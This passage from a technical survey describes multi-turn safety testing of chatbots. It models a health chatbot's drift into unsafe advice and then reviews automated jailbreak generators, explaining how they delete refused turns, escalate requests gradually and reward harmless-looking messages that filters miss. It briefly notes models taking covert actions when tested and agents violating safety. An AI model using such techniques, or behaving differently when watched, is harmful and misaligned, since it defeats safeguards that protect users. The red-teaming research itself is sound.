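| mentions cost, travel or work | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| asks to wait until tomorrow | 25% | 16% | 20% |
| plays the symptom down | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| suggests a harmless explanation | 30% | 16% | 20% |
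| **Average** | **20%** | **10%** | **30%** |

The mapper has twenty fixed wordings for each class. It picks one at random, records its choice, and adds the symptom if this is the first message. None of the wordings contains a new medical fact, because a new fact could change the correct advice. The tester also has to include the resistance deliberately. Mittal and colleagues note that simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default, so they wrote pushback and minimising into their scenarios.

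How the tester resets a session depends on where the service keeps the history. *Multi-Turn Conversations*, Palo Alto Networks' guide to its automated testing product, describes two cases. If the server stores the conversation, the testing program creates a new session and sends its identifier with every message. If the server stores nothing, the program only needs to send an empty history.

### From transition rates to a failure rate

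Suppose the simulated user picks each class equally often on every turn, so that the averages in the table apply. Let Nₜ, Bₜ and Uₜ be the shares of sessions in the neutral, borderline and unsafe states after t turns. Then

Nₜ₊₁ = 0.80Nₜ + 0.30Bₜ

Bₜ₊₁ = 0.20Nₜ + 0.60Bₜ

Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ + 0.10Bₜ

All sessions start in the neutral state. After one turn, 20% are borderline and none are unsafe. On the second turn, a tenth of the borderline sessions become unsafe, which is 2% of all sessions. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table.

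| Turn | Neutral | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 64.4% | 30.8% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 31.4% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 31.0% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 30.2% | 14.1% |
| 7 | 53.6% | 29.3% | 17.1% |
| 8 | 51.7% | 28.3% | 20.1% |
| 9 | 49.8% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 48.0% | 26.3% | 25.6% |

About 26% of this chatbot's conversations become unsafe within ten turns, but the first reply is never unsafe. A single-turn test would therefore give a failure rate of zero, no matter how many times the tester ran it.

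The 26% applies only to users who pick the classes equally often. If the rates in the first table hold however often the user repeats a message, someone who plays the symptom down on every turn has a 51% chance of an unsafe reply within ten turns, while someone who only repeats the symptom has about a 1% chance. The tester can calculate both figures without running any more conversations, which is one of the main advantages of a state model.

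The model also predicts that every conversation eventually becomes unsafe, after 30 turns on average. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) model the risk level of AI agents that handle files and send emails as a chain with an absorbing "violated" state, and similarly conclude that every agent will violate safety if left unsupervised for long enough. But only 4% of their system-administration runs ended in a violation. The conclusion follows from assuming that the risk never falls to zero, so a tester shouldn't use such a model for conversations much longer than the ones used to build it.

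### What the campaign costs

The tester has to estimate the rates. Two live states (neutral and borderline) and eight message classes give 16 pairs, and testing each pair 30 times takes 480 conversations. In each conversation, the tester resends a saved history that ends in the chosen state, adds one message and labels the reply. The 30 repeats of a pair should each use a different history.

For a rate p estimated from n conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is

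1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 30, this is about 11 percentage points. The formula is rough for so few failures, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 failures in 30 is also wide, at 2% to 27%. The tester couldn't tell whether playing the symptom down is riskier than repeating it.

To get the margin down to two points, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 864

repeats per pair, or 13,824 conversations in all. If the service doesn't accept saved histories, the cost rises further. A session takes five turns on average to reach the borderline state for the first time, so each borderline test needs about six replies from the chatbot instead of one. The whole campaign then takes about 48,000 replies, and each test also needs a call to the judge.

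Many of these conversations are needed only to estimate a separate rate for every class. If the tester needs only the average chance of going from borderline to unsafe, the 30 repeats for each of the eight classes can be pooled into 240 conversations, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. That margin still matters over ten turns. An average of 6% instead of 10% would lower the ten-turn failure rate to 17%, and an average of 14% would raise it to 33%.

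A tester who wants only the ten-turn failure rate for this mix of users can skip the model and measure the rate directly. Running 480 live conversations, each stopped at the first unsafe reply or after ten turns, takes about 4,300 replies and gives the rate to within four percentage points. These conversations also provide about 150 borderline turns for each message class, so the tester can estimate the transition rates from the same data. Saved histories are most useful when the tester wants to examine one class closely or when the borderline state is rare.

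### Checking the model on fresh conversations

To check the model, the tester runs 400 new ten-turn conversations with symptoms and wordings not used to estimate the rates. The model predicts that about 8 will be unsafe by the second turn, 44 by the fifth and 102 by the tenth.

The result doesn't have to match the model's prediction exactly. If the rates come from only 480 single-reply tests, a final failure rate from about 16% to 36% would be consistent with the model, once we allow for chance in both samples. So a small campaign produces a model that is hard to prove wrong, and passing the check is weak evidence that the model is right.

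The medication study provides a real example of a failed check. If we apply the model with the transition rates between Jamil and Schmitt's first two turns, it predicts that 85% of conversations will contain an unsafe reply by the third turn. The actual figure was 72%, because the risk of an unsafe reply after a safe one was much lower at the third turn than at the second.

A failed check shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The tester should first repeat some of the original tests to check whether the chatbot or the judge changed between the two sets of conversations. The tester can then compare sessions that the model treats as identical. For example, the next reply might be unsafe 5% of the time when the chatbot has hedged once and 15% of the time when it has hedged twice in a row. The tester would then need to split the borderline state in two, which raises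 the number of pairs from 16 to 24 and the smallest campaign from 480 conversations to 720.

The turn number may matter too. Salmani and Lewis found that as their long conversations went on, the simulated user's messages were rated safe more often, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. Some of these messages may still have pursued the harmful goal indirectly, but the result is a reason to test each message class both early and late in a conversation.

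A model may also fail because it mixes different situations. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's combined model, agents at "mild" risk had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% for agents at "critical" risk. This was because the mild state occurred mostly in research and communication tasks, all of which ended in violations, while the critical state occurred in every kind of task. When each kind of task had its own model, the chance of a violation from mild risk was 85% in communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging. A tester of the health chatbot might likewise need a separate model for each language or group of symptoms.

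A model can fail a formal check and still be good enough. Dhodapkar and Pishori's model predicted an agent's next risk level correctly 75% of the time from the current level alone, and 82% of the time when it also used the previous one. A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current level matters, but when used as a warning system, each version caught 36 of the 38 violations in the test runs and raised 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs. These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the agent ran each task several times and the test runs probably included tasks from the training data. The health campaign therefore needs new symptoms for its check.

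### Testing again after an update

After the campaign, its saved histories, wordings and judging instructions can serve as a regression test, which checks whether an update has made the chatbot worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, its instructions, or the documents it searches change. The judging instructions have to stay fixed as well. Mittal and colleagues revised their evaluation criteria between rounds, which is sensible while developing a test but makes the rounds harder to compare.

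*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change, the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

where g(x) is the outcome for request x, such as answering or refusing. For a chatbot with random replies, D can be large when nothing has changed. From the borderline state, our chatbot's next state is neutral 30% of the time, borderline 60% and unsafe 10%. Two runs of the same version would therefore disagree 54% of the time (1 − 0.3² − 0.6² − 0.1²). The tester should compare how often each outcome occurs under the two versions, or at least measure D between two runs of the old version first.

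The same problem affects daily tests. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that repeats its full set of tests on a deployed chatbot every day and treats any new failure as a sign that the model's behaviour has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the service may have changed without notice. That may be right, but random variation in the model's replies would also sometimes produce a pass followed by a failure.

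To have an 80% chance of noticing that a rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, the tester needs about 200 conversations with each version. The smallest campaign includes 240 from the borderline state, so it could detect this rise in the average across all classes. Detecting the rise separately in each class would take about 1,600 borderline conversations per version. A rise from 10% to 20% would be serious, because it would increase the ten-turn failure rate from 26% to 42%.

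Testing the 16 pairs separately also causes false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one across all 16 is 56%. The tester can look at the average first, or require stronger evidence for each pair.

A fixed set of requests can also miss changes in behaviour it doesn't cover. In the retail agent that Lin and colleagues tested, all three test sets missed the same four planted faults. *RADE* therefore recommends running a fresh set of requests alongside the fixed one. For the health chatbot, this would mean testing it with new symptoms and some live conversations.

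A chatbot's behaviour can change a great deal without a new model, so a tester who waits for a new model name before retesting can miss the change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update to the filters that switch biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. The update reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and the company expected to see the difference in everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

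### Obstacles on a live service

The calculations assume that every session starts from the same state, but hidden memory on the server can make this assumption false. The safety notes that OpenAI carries from one ChatGPT conversation to another currently cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they probably wouldn't affect this campaign, but another service might remember that a user keeps reporting urgent symptoms. The tester can check for such effects by running the same conversations on a new account and on one already used for hundreds of tests. Running the tests in random order also stops any leftover memory from affecting one message class more than the others.

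Switching between models can look like a change of state. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when a safety filter flags certain requests, the Claude app answers with a less capable model and keeps using it for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. By contrast, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, has said that ChatGPT chooses a model for each message and that any switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

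If one message can change the model behind every later reply, the active model is part of the state. Recording it would double the live states to four and the pairs to 32. The tester also has to use the same interface as the public, because Anthropic's API doesn't switch models automatically by default.

A company may ban the tester's account before the campaign is finished. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures don't show how many of the accounts belonged to testers, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Bans can also make the chatbot look safer than it is if they follow the most alarming conversations and leave those conversations out of the data.

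Permission from the company is the best protection. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard agreement for authorising good-faith tests of AI systems. But the company being tested may treat an approved account differently from an ordinary one. Anthropic says it considers how much it trusts an account when refining its filters, so the tester should repeat a few harmless conversations on an ordinary account to compare the results.

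Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and the research group Apollo in which models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), however, cites work in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models, and another study that found little or no effect on the answers of several public models.

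*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour. Similar levels of suspicion are easier to arrange for a health chatbot than for a dangerous task that rarely comes up. People ask about urgent symptoms every day, and the tester can base the wordings on real messages that users have agreed to share. The tester can then ask the model to tell real conversations from simulated ones. If it can, the tester then compares how often it hedges or withdraws its advice in each group when the symptoms and message classes are the same.

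## How automated multi-turn attack generators search

The tester of the health chatbot chose the messages in advance and measured how often each kind led to bad advice. An attack generator instead starts with one harmful goal and keeps changing the conversation until a reply achieves that goal or the budget runs out. Researchers have published dozens of these programs, and most use the same basic loop.

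### The shared loop

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five well-known generators from interchangeable parts. All five repeat these steps:

1. A strategy sets the general course of the conversation, such as a persona or an order of topics.
2. The generator writes the next message, or takes it from a plan.
3. The target, meaning the chatbot under test, replies.
4. An evaluator scores the reply. It may be a judge, a refusal detector or a measure of how similar the reply is to the goal.
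5. A controller decides whether to advance to the next turn, retry with a revised message, restart from an earlier turn, or stop.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe much the same loop in their survey. In their version, the attacker stores its current strategy, the history of every open conversation, and any notes shared between those conversations. This is a record of what the attacker has tried and seen, and it doesn't include an estimate of which state the target is in.

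Their survey sorts 45 attack methods by how they organise a harmful intent, and a method can have more than one label:

- **Dialogue escalation** (40 methods) shapes the content of successive messages so that a later request seems to follow naturally.
- **Strategy refinement** (32 methods) changes the plan itself, either on a schedule or in response to feedback.
- **Trajectory branching** (8 methods) explores several linked conversations and uses what happens in one to guide the others.
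- **Session splitting** (3 methods) divides the goal among isolated sessions and combines the answers outside them.

Two reviewers working independently agreed on the labels for 40 of the 45 methods. But 28 methods have both of the first two labels, so the scheme separates the most common designs poorly. The labels also give little information about when a generator uses feedback. SEMA has the strategy refinement label even though it doesn't use the target's replies during an attack. Foot-in-the-Door repairs its plan after a refusal but doesn't have that label.

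### Crescendo

Crescendo begins with harmless questions on a related subject and moves towards the goal by building on the target's own answers. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) describes an automated version in which GPT-4 writes each question and keeps a private log alongside the conversation. The log contains every question so far, a summary of each answer, and a judge's verdict on how much of the task the answer completed. This judge sometimes marks a successful attack as a failure because the answer is harmful, so a second judge checks its explanation.

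When another judge detects a refusal, the program deletes the refused question from the target's history, keeps it in the private log and writes a new question. This keeps refusals out of the target's history, where they made further refusals more likely in the STAR experiments. Users can also remove refusals this way in chat products that let them edit earlier messages, so these histories, unlike STAR's rewritten replies, can occur in ordinary use.

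The program makes ten runs per goal and carries no information from one run to the next. Each run allows up to ten rounds and up to ten deleted questions. In the published algorithm, a deleted question also uses up a round, so the limit on deletions can never take effect.

Later researchers used different limits. *PsychoPass* (2026) allowed eight turns and two deletions, while *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allowed five turns and one deletion. Two results for "Crescendo" may therefore come from quite different amounts of searching.

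### Plans that the generator repairs

In *Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a language model drafts several series of questions, and the program picks the most promising one. After each reply from the target, the program measures S(t), how close the reply is in meaning to the harmful goal. It compares S(t) with S(t−1), the similarity at the previous turn, and with S′(t), the similarity of the reply when the target gets the same message without any history.

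Suppose the previous reply had a similarity of 0.40. The table applies their rules to four invented cases.

| With history, S(t) | Without history, S′(t) | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Moves to the next turn |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | Rewrites the message |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | Goes back one turn |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | Rewrites the message |

In the third case, the message sent without the history does better than the previous turn did, so the program attributes the problem to the history and removes part of it. This is the closest any of the main generators comes to testing for state, because the program sends the same message after two different histories and compares the results. But it samples only one reply per history, so random variation can change the direction of the search. Similarity is also a crude signal, since a reply explaining why something is dangerous may be close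 in meaning to the goal. A separate judge decides whether the attack has succeeded.

ActorAttack, later renamed ActorBreaker, varies the subject more. According to *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), a language model builds a two-layer tree of people and other things connected with the goal, each of which can start a series of questions. The tree contains topics but no information about how the target behaves. An optional setting lets the attacker revise its questions during the conversation. C3LLM builds its graph of questions in a similar way to ActorAttack's tree.

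*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) plans a series of requests that rise from harmless to the full goal, with twelve levels in the main experiments. When the target refuses a request, the program deletes it and checks whether the target's previous answer fulfilled the request that prompted it. If it didn't, the program asks the target to revise that answer to match the request. Otherwise, the program writes a new request, between the last accepted one and the refused one in severity, and rewords it until the target accepts.

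The second repair resembles searching for a boundary by repeatedly narrowing an interval. Each accepted request, paired with the refused one above it, shows roughly where the chatbot stops complying after that conversation history. Foot-in-the-Door uses these pairs only to get past the refusal, while a tester who wanted to understand the chatbot would keep them and compare them across histories.

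### Several agents and several branches

*X-Teaming* (2025) divides the work among several language models. A planner writes ten plans at a time, each with its own persona, context and series of steps. For each further batch, it receives the earlier plans so that it can make the new ones different. An attacker works through a plan, moving to the next step as long as the score from a judge keeps rising. When the score stops rising, an optimiser revises the message. The planner can also add steps to a plan that proves too short.

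Asking for different plans mildly rewards novelty, but each plan only has to differ from the others, so ten varied plans could all fail at the same point for the same reason.

GOAT uses a single attacker model instead of a team. The attacker chooses from a list of known techniques, reads the target's reply, and revises its approach after a failed attempt. Its memory consists of the conversation and its own earlier reasoning.

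TAP, an earlier method, keeps a tree of candidate prompts, writes variations on the promising ones and discards the rest. Each branch revises a single prompt rather than adding a turn. Tempest extends this search to conversations by continuing several branches at once, one turn at a time, and using information from partial compliance in one branch to guide the others.

A tree has a separate branch for every history, even when the differences don't affect what the target does next. With four possible messages at each of five turns, a full tree contains 1,024 conversations. A state model merges histories that lead to similar behaviour, so a model with three states and four message classes has twelve transitions. Without merging, a tree search can use much of its budget on branches that are all in the same state.

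### Learning to attack

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train an attacker called DialTree. In training, DialTree tries four messages from each point in a conversation, for up to five turns. It drops branches that are malformed or off topic, and if too many remain, it keeps a random selection.

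A conversation earns a reward of 1 if a safety classifier rates any reply as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The training method compares each reward R with those of other conversations about the same goal:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 8 conversations out of 32 succeed, each success gets an advantage A of about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The attacker then becomes more likely to write messages like those in the successful conversations. Guo and colleagues report that the attacker discovered strategies absent from its training examples. But repeating a successful strategy gets the same reward as succeeding with a new one, so the reward itself doesn't encourage the attacker to look for different failures.

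DialTree uses the tree only in training, to limit the number of queries during an attack. When it attacks a new target, it holds a single conversation and chooses each message based on the goal and the full history.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, trained two models that work together. The first knows the goal and chooses a guide for the next turn, such as a persona or a kind of follow-up question. The second never sees the goal and writes a message that follows the guide. The immediate reward for the first model is

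harm of the reply − harm of the message

where Llama Guard estimates both. A message rated 0.1 that draws a reply rated 0.7 earns 0.6, while an openly harmful message rated 0.8 earns only 0.1 for a reply rated 0.9. This favours harmless-looking messages that a filter is less likely to notice.

Belaire and colleagues describe the conversation as a Markov decision process, the same kind of model a tester would try to learn from a chatbot. But they treat every possible conversation history as a separate state and take the transition probabilities from the target model, so their description is no smaller than the system it describes.

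They do compress the history in another way. A network called a critic estimates how much reward the attacker can still expect from each history if it uses a given guide. These estimates help choose the next guide, but they can't replace a state model, because two histories with equal estimates may lead to very different responses to messages this attacker would never send.

### Plans written without feedback

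*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that writes all its messages at once, without seeing the target's replies, and a program then sends them in order. Feng and colleagues argue that reacting to each reply makes the search much larger and lets cautious replies pull the conversation towards a harmless subject.

The replies matter only in training, where the reward depends on the final one:

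R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

All three scores lie between 0 and 1, and alignment measures whether the reply still addresses the original goal. A reply with a risk of 0.9 and a detail of 0.7 has an overall score of 0.8 if its alignment is 1, but only 0.16 if its alignment is 0.2.

With a fixed plan, as with any live replay, a message may not fit the reply before it. The attacker also can't recover from a refusal or stop after an early success. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a successor that reads each reply and decides for itself whether to continue. They wanted to avoid calling a judge during the attack, since a judge's ratings vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. A generator that stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply will sometimes stop because the judge made a mistake.

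Rewarding success alone didn't teach SEMA-Auto when to stop. Within one or two training updates, it either always stopped after the first turn or never stopped. The fix was to train it on the correct decision at each turn, which was to stop if the last reply's reward was at least 0.9. GPT-4.1 calculated that reward, so although SEMA-Auto no longer consults a judge during an attack, it still depends on GPT-4.1's judgments of success and may have learned some of its mistakes.

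### Whether Mastermind is a fuzzer

*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes its generator, Mastermind, as using grey-box fuzzing. Mastermind first runs practice attacks on a public model with 200 harmful requests. When an attack succeeds, a language model writes a general description of the strategy behind it. Mastermind groups similar descriptions, merges duplicates, and repeats this until the size of the collection stabilises.

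It then attacks a new target by searching for a good combination of these strategies. Each combination is a list with one entry per strategy, which is one if the strategy is in use and zero if not. The search starts from combinations that worked on similar goals. It favours those that a judge scores highest, creates new ones by taking each entry from one of two existing combinations, and flips a few entries at random.

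To test a combination, a planner turns it into a series of steps and an executor writes the messages. After each reply, a controller decides whether to proceed, rewrite the message or give up. The combination's score is the highest score given to any reply in the conversation.

The single-prompt tool LLM-Fuzzer is a useful comparison. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, start from jailbreak templates written by people and use a language model to alter them. The tool stores every altered template that produces a harmful reply. Its selection rule also spreads effort across the collection, because otherwise most new templates would descend from a few early successes. Here is how both tools compare with a protocol fuzzer:

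| Part | AFLNet | LLM-Fuzzer | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Recorded sessions | Templates written by people | Strategies that worked on similar goals |
| What it changes | Messages sent in a chosen state | The wording of a template | The combination of strategies |
| What it favours | New states, transitions or code branches | Templates that produce harmful replies | Combinations with high judge scores |
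| Where each test starts | A fresh server, followed by a saved prefix | An empty conversation | An empty conversation |
| How it detects a failure | A crash | A check for harmful content | A judge |

Mastermind is a fuzzer in a broad sense, because it generates inputs, alters them automatically and uses the results to choose the next ones. The term "grey-box" fits less well, because it normally means that a fuzzer gets some information from inside the program, such as which branches of code ran. Mastermind receives only the target's text, and Li, He and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that their attacker has black-box access. Yu and colleagues are more careful, noting that LLM-Fuzzer has neither code coverage nor crashes to guide it.

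The larger difference is that AFLNet keeps a sequence that does something new, even if nothing has gone wrong, while Mastermind ranks combinations by how close they come to one harmful goal. Mastermind is closer to the directed fuzzers used in software testing, which steer towards a chosen place in a program.

Mastermind also lacks the parts that make protocol fuzzing stateful. It doesn't pick a state of the target and test from there. Its list of ones and zeros specifies which strategies to use, but the planner chooses their order. That order can determine whether a fault appears, as with the faulty login server. Mastermind is therefore best understood as a genetic search over attack strategies.

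### The generators as stateful tests

The next table shows which parts of a stateful tester each generator has. "Saved turns" means earlier points in a conversation that the generator can return to and continue from during an attack.

| Generator | Model of the target's states | Saved turns | Coverage or novelty signal | When it starts again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | None | Last accepted turn | None | For each of ten runs |
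| Chain of Attack | None, but compares replies with and without history | Earlier turns in the chain | None | Can remove turns one by one |
| ActorAttack | None, only a map of topics | Current conversation | Varied topics | For each new series of questions |
| Foot-in-the-Door | None | Last accepted turn | None | For each of three attempts |
| X-Teaming | None | Current conversation | Asks for varied plans | For each new plan |
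| GOAT | None | Current conversation | None | For each new attempt |
| TAP | None | None, only stored prompts | None | For each prompt |
| Tempest | None | Several branches | None | Continues from open branches |
| DialTree | Every history is a state | Current conversation | None | For each new attempt |
| Hierarchical method | Every history is a state, with an estimated value | Current conversation | None | For each new attempt |
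| SEMA | None | None | None | For each new plan |
| Mastermind | None | Last accepted turn | None | For each combination |
| LLM-Fuzzer | None | None, only stored templates | Spreads effort across templates | For each prompt |

Attack generators work best when they can save the conversation after each successful turn and retry from that point. Suppose a target accepts the right message 30% of the time at each of five turns. A single run has a 0.24% chance of getting through all five without a refusal. If the generator can delete refusals and make up to ten attempts at each turn, its chance rises to 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. The finished conversation shows only the five accepted messages, so it looks much easier to produce than it was.

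Unlike AFLNet, these generators don't keep a library of saved conversations organised by the state they reach. They use a promising turn to pursue the current goal, but usually start the next goal without it. Mastermind carries strategies from one goal to another, but not conversations.

Unlike the W-method, none of the generators guarantees how a system will behave if it passes every test. Most stop after a success or a fixed number of turns or queries. Weng, Jin and colleagues don't state a limit on rewording an intermediate request. If a generator reaches its limit without a success, the result shows only that this search failed.

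*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner designed for a contest between teams attacking and defending coding assistants. The planner keeps a more explicit record of the target than the main designs do. It first tries different attacks on each target, then chooses the attacks and goals that seem most likely to work. This produces a rough map of the target's weaknesses, but the map doesn't distinguish the states of a conversation.

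A judge's false alarm adds an error to that map and can misdirect later attacks. For malicious code, Horal and colleagues therefore chose a judge whose flags were correct 88% of the time, even though it missed a quarter of the malicious examples. The most sensitive judge missed only about 1%, but more than a third of its flags were wrong.

*DREAM* (2025) generates attacks on AI agents that act in several environments. After every action, it updates a belief state, a record of what it has learned, and uses it to choose the next action. The belief state mainly covers the environments and the information available in them, so it would need considerable changes to describe how a chatbot's willingness to comply develops.

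### Pursuing one goal or mapping behaviour

The two approaches solve different mathematical problems. Given a harmful goal g, a generator looks for messages that maximise

E[ maxₜ J(g, rₜ) ]

where J is the judge's score for reply rₜ, the maximum is over the turns, and E is the average over the target's random replies. A stateful tester tries to estimate

P(o, s′ | s, i)

the chance of each reply label and next state, for every state and message class. The generator can stop at its first success. The tester records that success alongside the refusals and continues until the estimates are precise enough.

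Pursuing a goal can take far fewer attempts than trying every possible series of messages. Suppose a tester has 20 message classes and only one series of five, out of 3.2 million, leads to a harmful reply. A generator that gets a reliable sign of progress after each correct message, and can return to the previous turn after a wrong one, needs at most 100 attempts. People trying to misuse a chatbot also have particular goals, and they need only one conversation that works. Such a conversation gives developers a concrete failure to fix.

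The saving depends on the score predicting the final harm, which it doesn't always do. In Li, Wulianghai and colleagues' experiments on the pace of escalation, one schedule on Llama-3 had an average harm score of 1.20 out of 5 after two steps and 4.54 after four. Another scored 2.48 after two steps and 3.74 after four. A generator that kept only the higher-scoring schedule after two steps would have dropped the one that ended up more harmful. Fuzzers that reward new behaviour are less likely to make this mistake, though they may spend most of their time on behaviour that doesn't lead to a harmful response.

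Mapping is better suited to questions that don't start from an attacker's goal, such as how often the health chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who only wants reassurance, or how often it sends people to a doctor unnecessarily. A generator looking for one harmful answer isn't designed to measure either rate. Testers can't estimate these rates from its successful conversations, because it chose its messages to make success more likely and may have deleted the refusals.

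A map can also help explain why an attack worked. The Crescendo paper did this on a small scale, analyzing a three-message conversation meant to get Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The estimated chance that the model would comply with the last message was 99.9% after both earlier turns, but 17.3% without the first. Crescendo's search alone wouldn't have shown how much that first turn mattered.

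Mapping covers only the message classes that the tester thought to include, and an attacker may use a different one. High coverage was also a poor guide to the number of failures in the chatbot and agent tests described earlier. A tester with a small budget who is looking for a rare and dangerous failure would probably learn more from a good generator than from mapping.

A generator can find a conversation that fails, and the tester can then save the conversation's history, remove the turns that aren't needed to reproduce the failure, and vary the rest to see how far the failure extends. For this to work, the generator has to log every reply, including those it deletes from the conversation.

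A generator could also reward coverage directly. Belaire and colleagues describe an earlier system, Rainbow Teaming, that alters prompts and keeps an archive covering different kinds of risk and styles of attack. It treats each round as an independent attempt, so its archive contains prompts instead of conversations. A multi-turn version could keep the most harmful conversation it finds for each combination of state and message class. The tester would need to define the states first, and a bad definition could make the archive look complete when it was missing an important kind of conversation history.

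## How well the attack generators do when measured alike

The builders of attack generators usually report that their programs succeed most of the time. Guo and colleagues report an average success rate of 81.5% for DialTree over 12 models, with one conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 HarmBench goals. Li, He and colleagues report 87% for Mastermind over 15 models, also on 200 HarmBench goals. Feng and colleagues report 75% for SEMA over three models on a 159-goal subset of HarmBench. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports up to 86% on Llama-3.1-8B for a program that rewrites its request after each failure.

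Many of these targets, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models, date from 2024, so results on them are now mainly of historical interest. Success rates against models from 2025 are lower but still high. DialTree succeeded on 71% of goals against Claude 4 Sonnet, and Mastermind succeeded on 60% against GPT-5.

We can't tell from these figures which generator is best, because research groups get very different results even for the same attack on the same model. The table shows what four groups report for four older attacks on GPT-4o, all with HarmBench goals.

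| Reported by | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues (STAR) | 46.0% | 17.5% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| Li, He and colleagues (Mastermind) | 44% | not tested | 28% | 81% |
| Guo and colleagues (DialTree) | not tested | not tested | 25.5% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues (MT-JailBench) | 74.2% | 92.5% | 64.8% | 87.9% |

Chain of Attack is the weakest of the four attacks in the first row and the strongest in the last. X-Teaming's rate ranges from 48% to 94%. The groups used different selections of goals, budgets, judges and versions of the attacks, any of which could explain the differences. The first three groups were also introducing their own generator, which scored highest each time. They had more reason to tune their own generator than a rival's.

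In SEMA's comparison, most of the rival attacks generated their messages in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini. Feng and colleagues then tried the same messages on other models, where the attacks couldn't adapt to the replies. The results on GPT-4.1-mini itself are fairer, and SEMA still led there, achieving 79.8% of HarmBench goals. The best rival, a fixed method that splits the request into pieces, achieved 62.3%, and Crescendo achieved 47.8%.

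### The MT-JailBench comparison

Zhang and colleagues removed most of these differences. They rebuilt Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorAttack and X-Teaming in one program and ran all five against the same four models on the same 159 HarmBench goals. They counted each message to the target and its reply as one interaction, including retries.

The researchers ran each attack with two budgets. With the large one, they used the inventors' setup and allowed up to 50 interactions per goal. With the small one, every attack had at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, and couldn't restart after a failure.

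The researchers also scored the results in two ways, first using each attack's own judge. They then counted a success only if three judges agreed: the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and a five-point judge of the kind that ActorAttack and X-Teaming use. Here are the results for GPT-5, the newest of the four models.

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, all judges | Small budget, all judges |
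|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorAttack | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranks last when judged by its own standard with its usual budget. With a small budget and all three judges, it ranks second, and the two attacks that had looked strongest fall to third and fifth.

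A smaller budget most hurts attacks that search widely. Chain of Attack lost 35 points on GPT-5 because it normally backtracks and retries repeatedly. ActorAttack, which can switch to a new topic, lost 20 points, and X-Teaming, which can switch to a new plan, lost 25. Crescendo barely changed, and its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3% with the smaller budget. Fewer interactions shouldn't help an attack, so differences of about five points are probably noise.

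Foot-in-the-Door's success rate depends the most on the choice of judge. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 86.8% of goals according to its own judge, but on 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. When Zhang and colleagues scored the attacks with one judge at a time, the Chain of Attack judge was generally about as lenient as the Foot-in-the-Door judge, but it gave Foot-in-the-Door less than half the success rate that the attack's own judge did. The researchers suggest that a judge designed alongside an attack may overfit to it.

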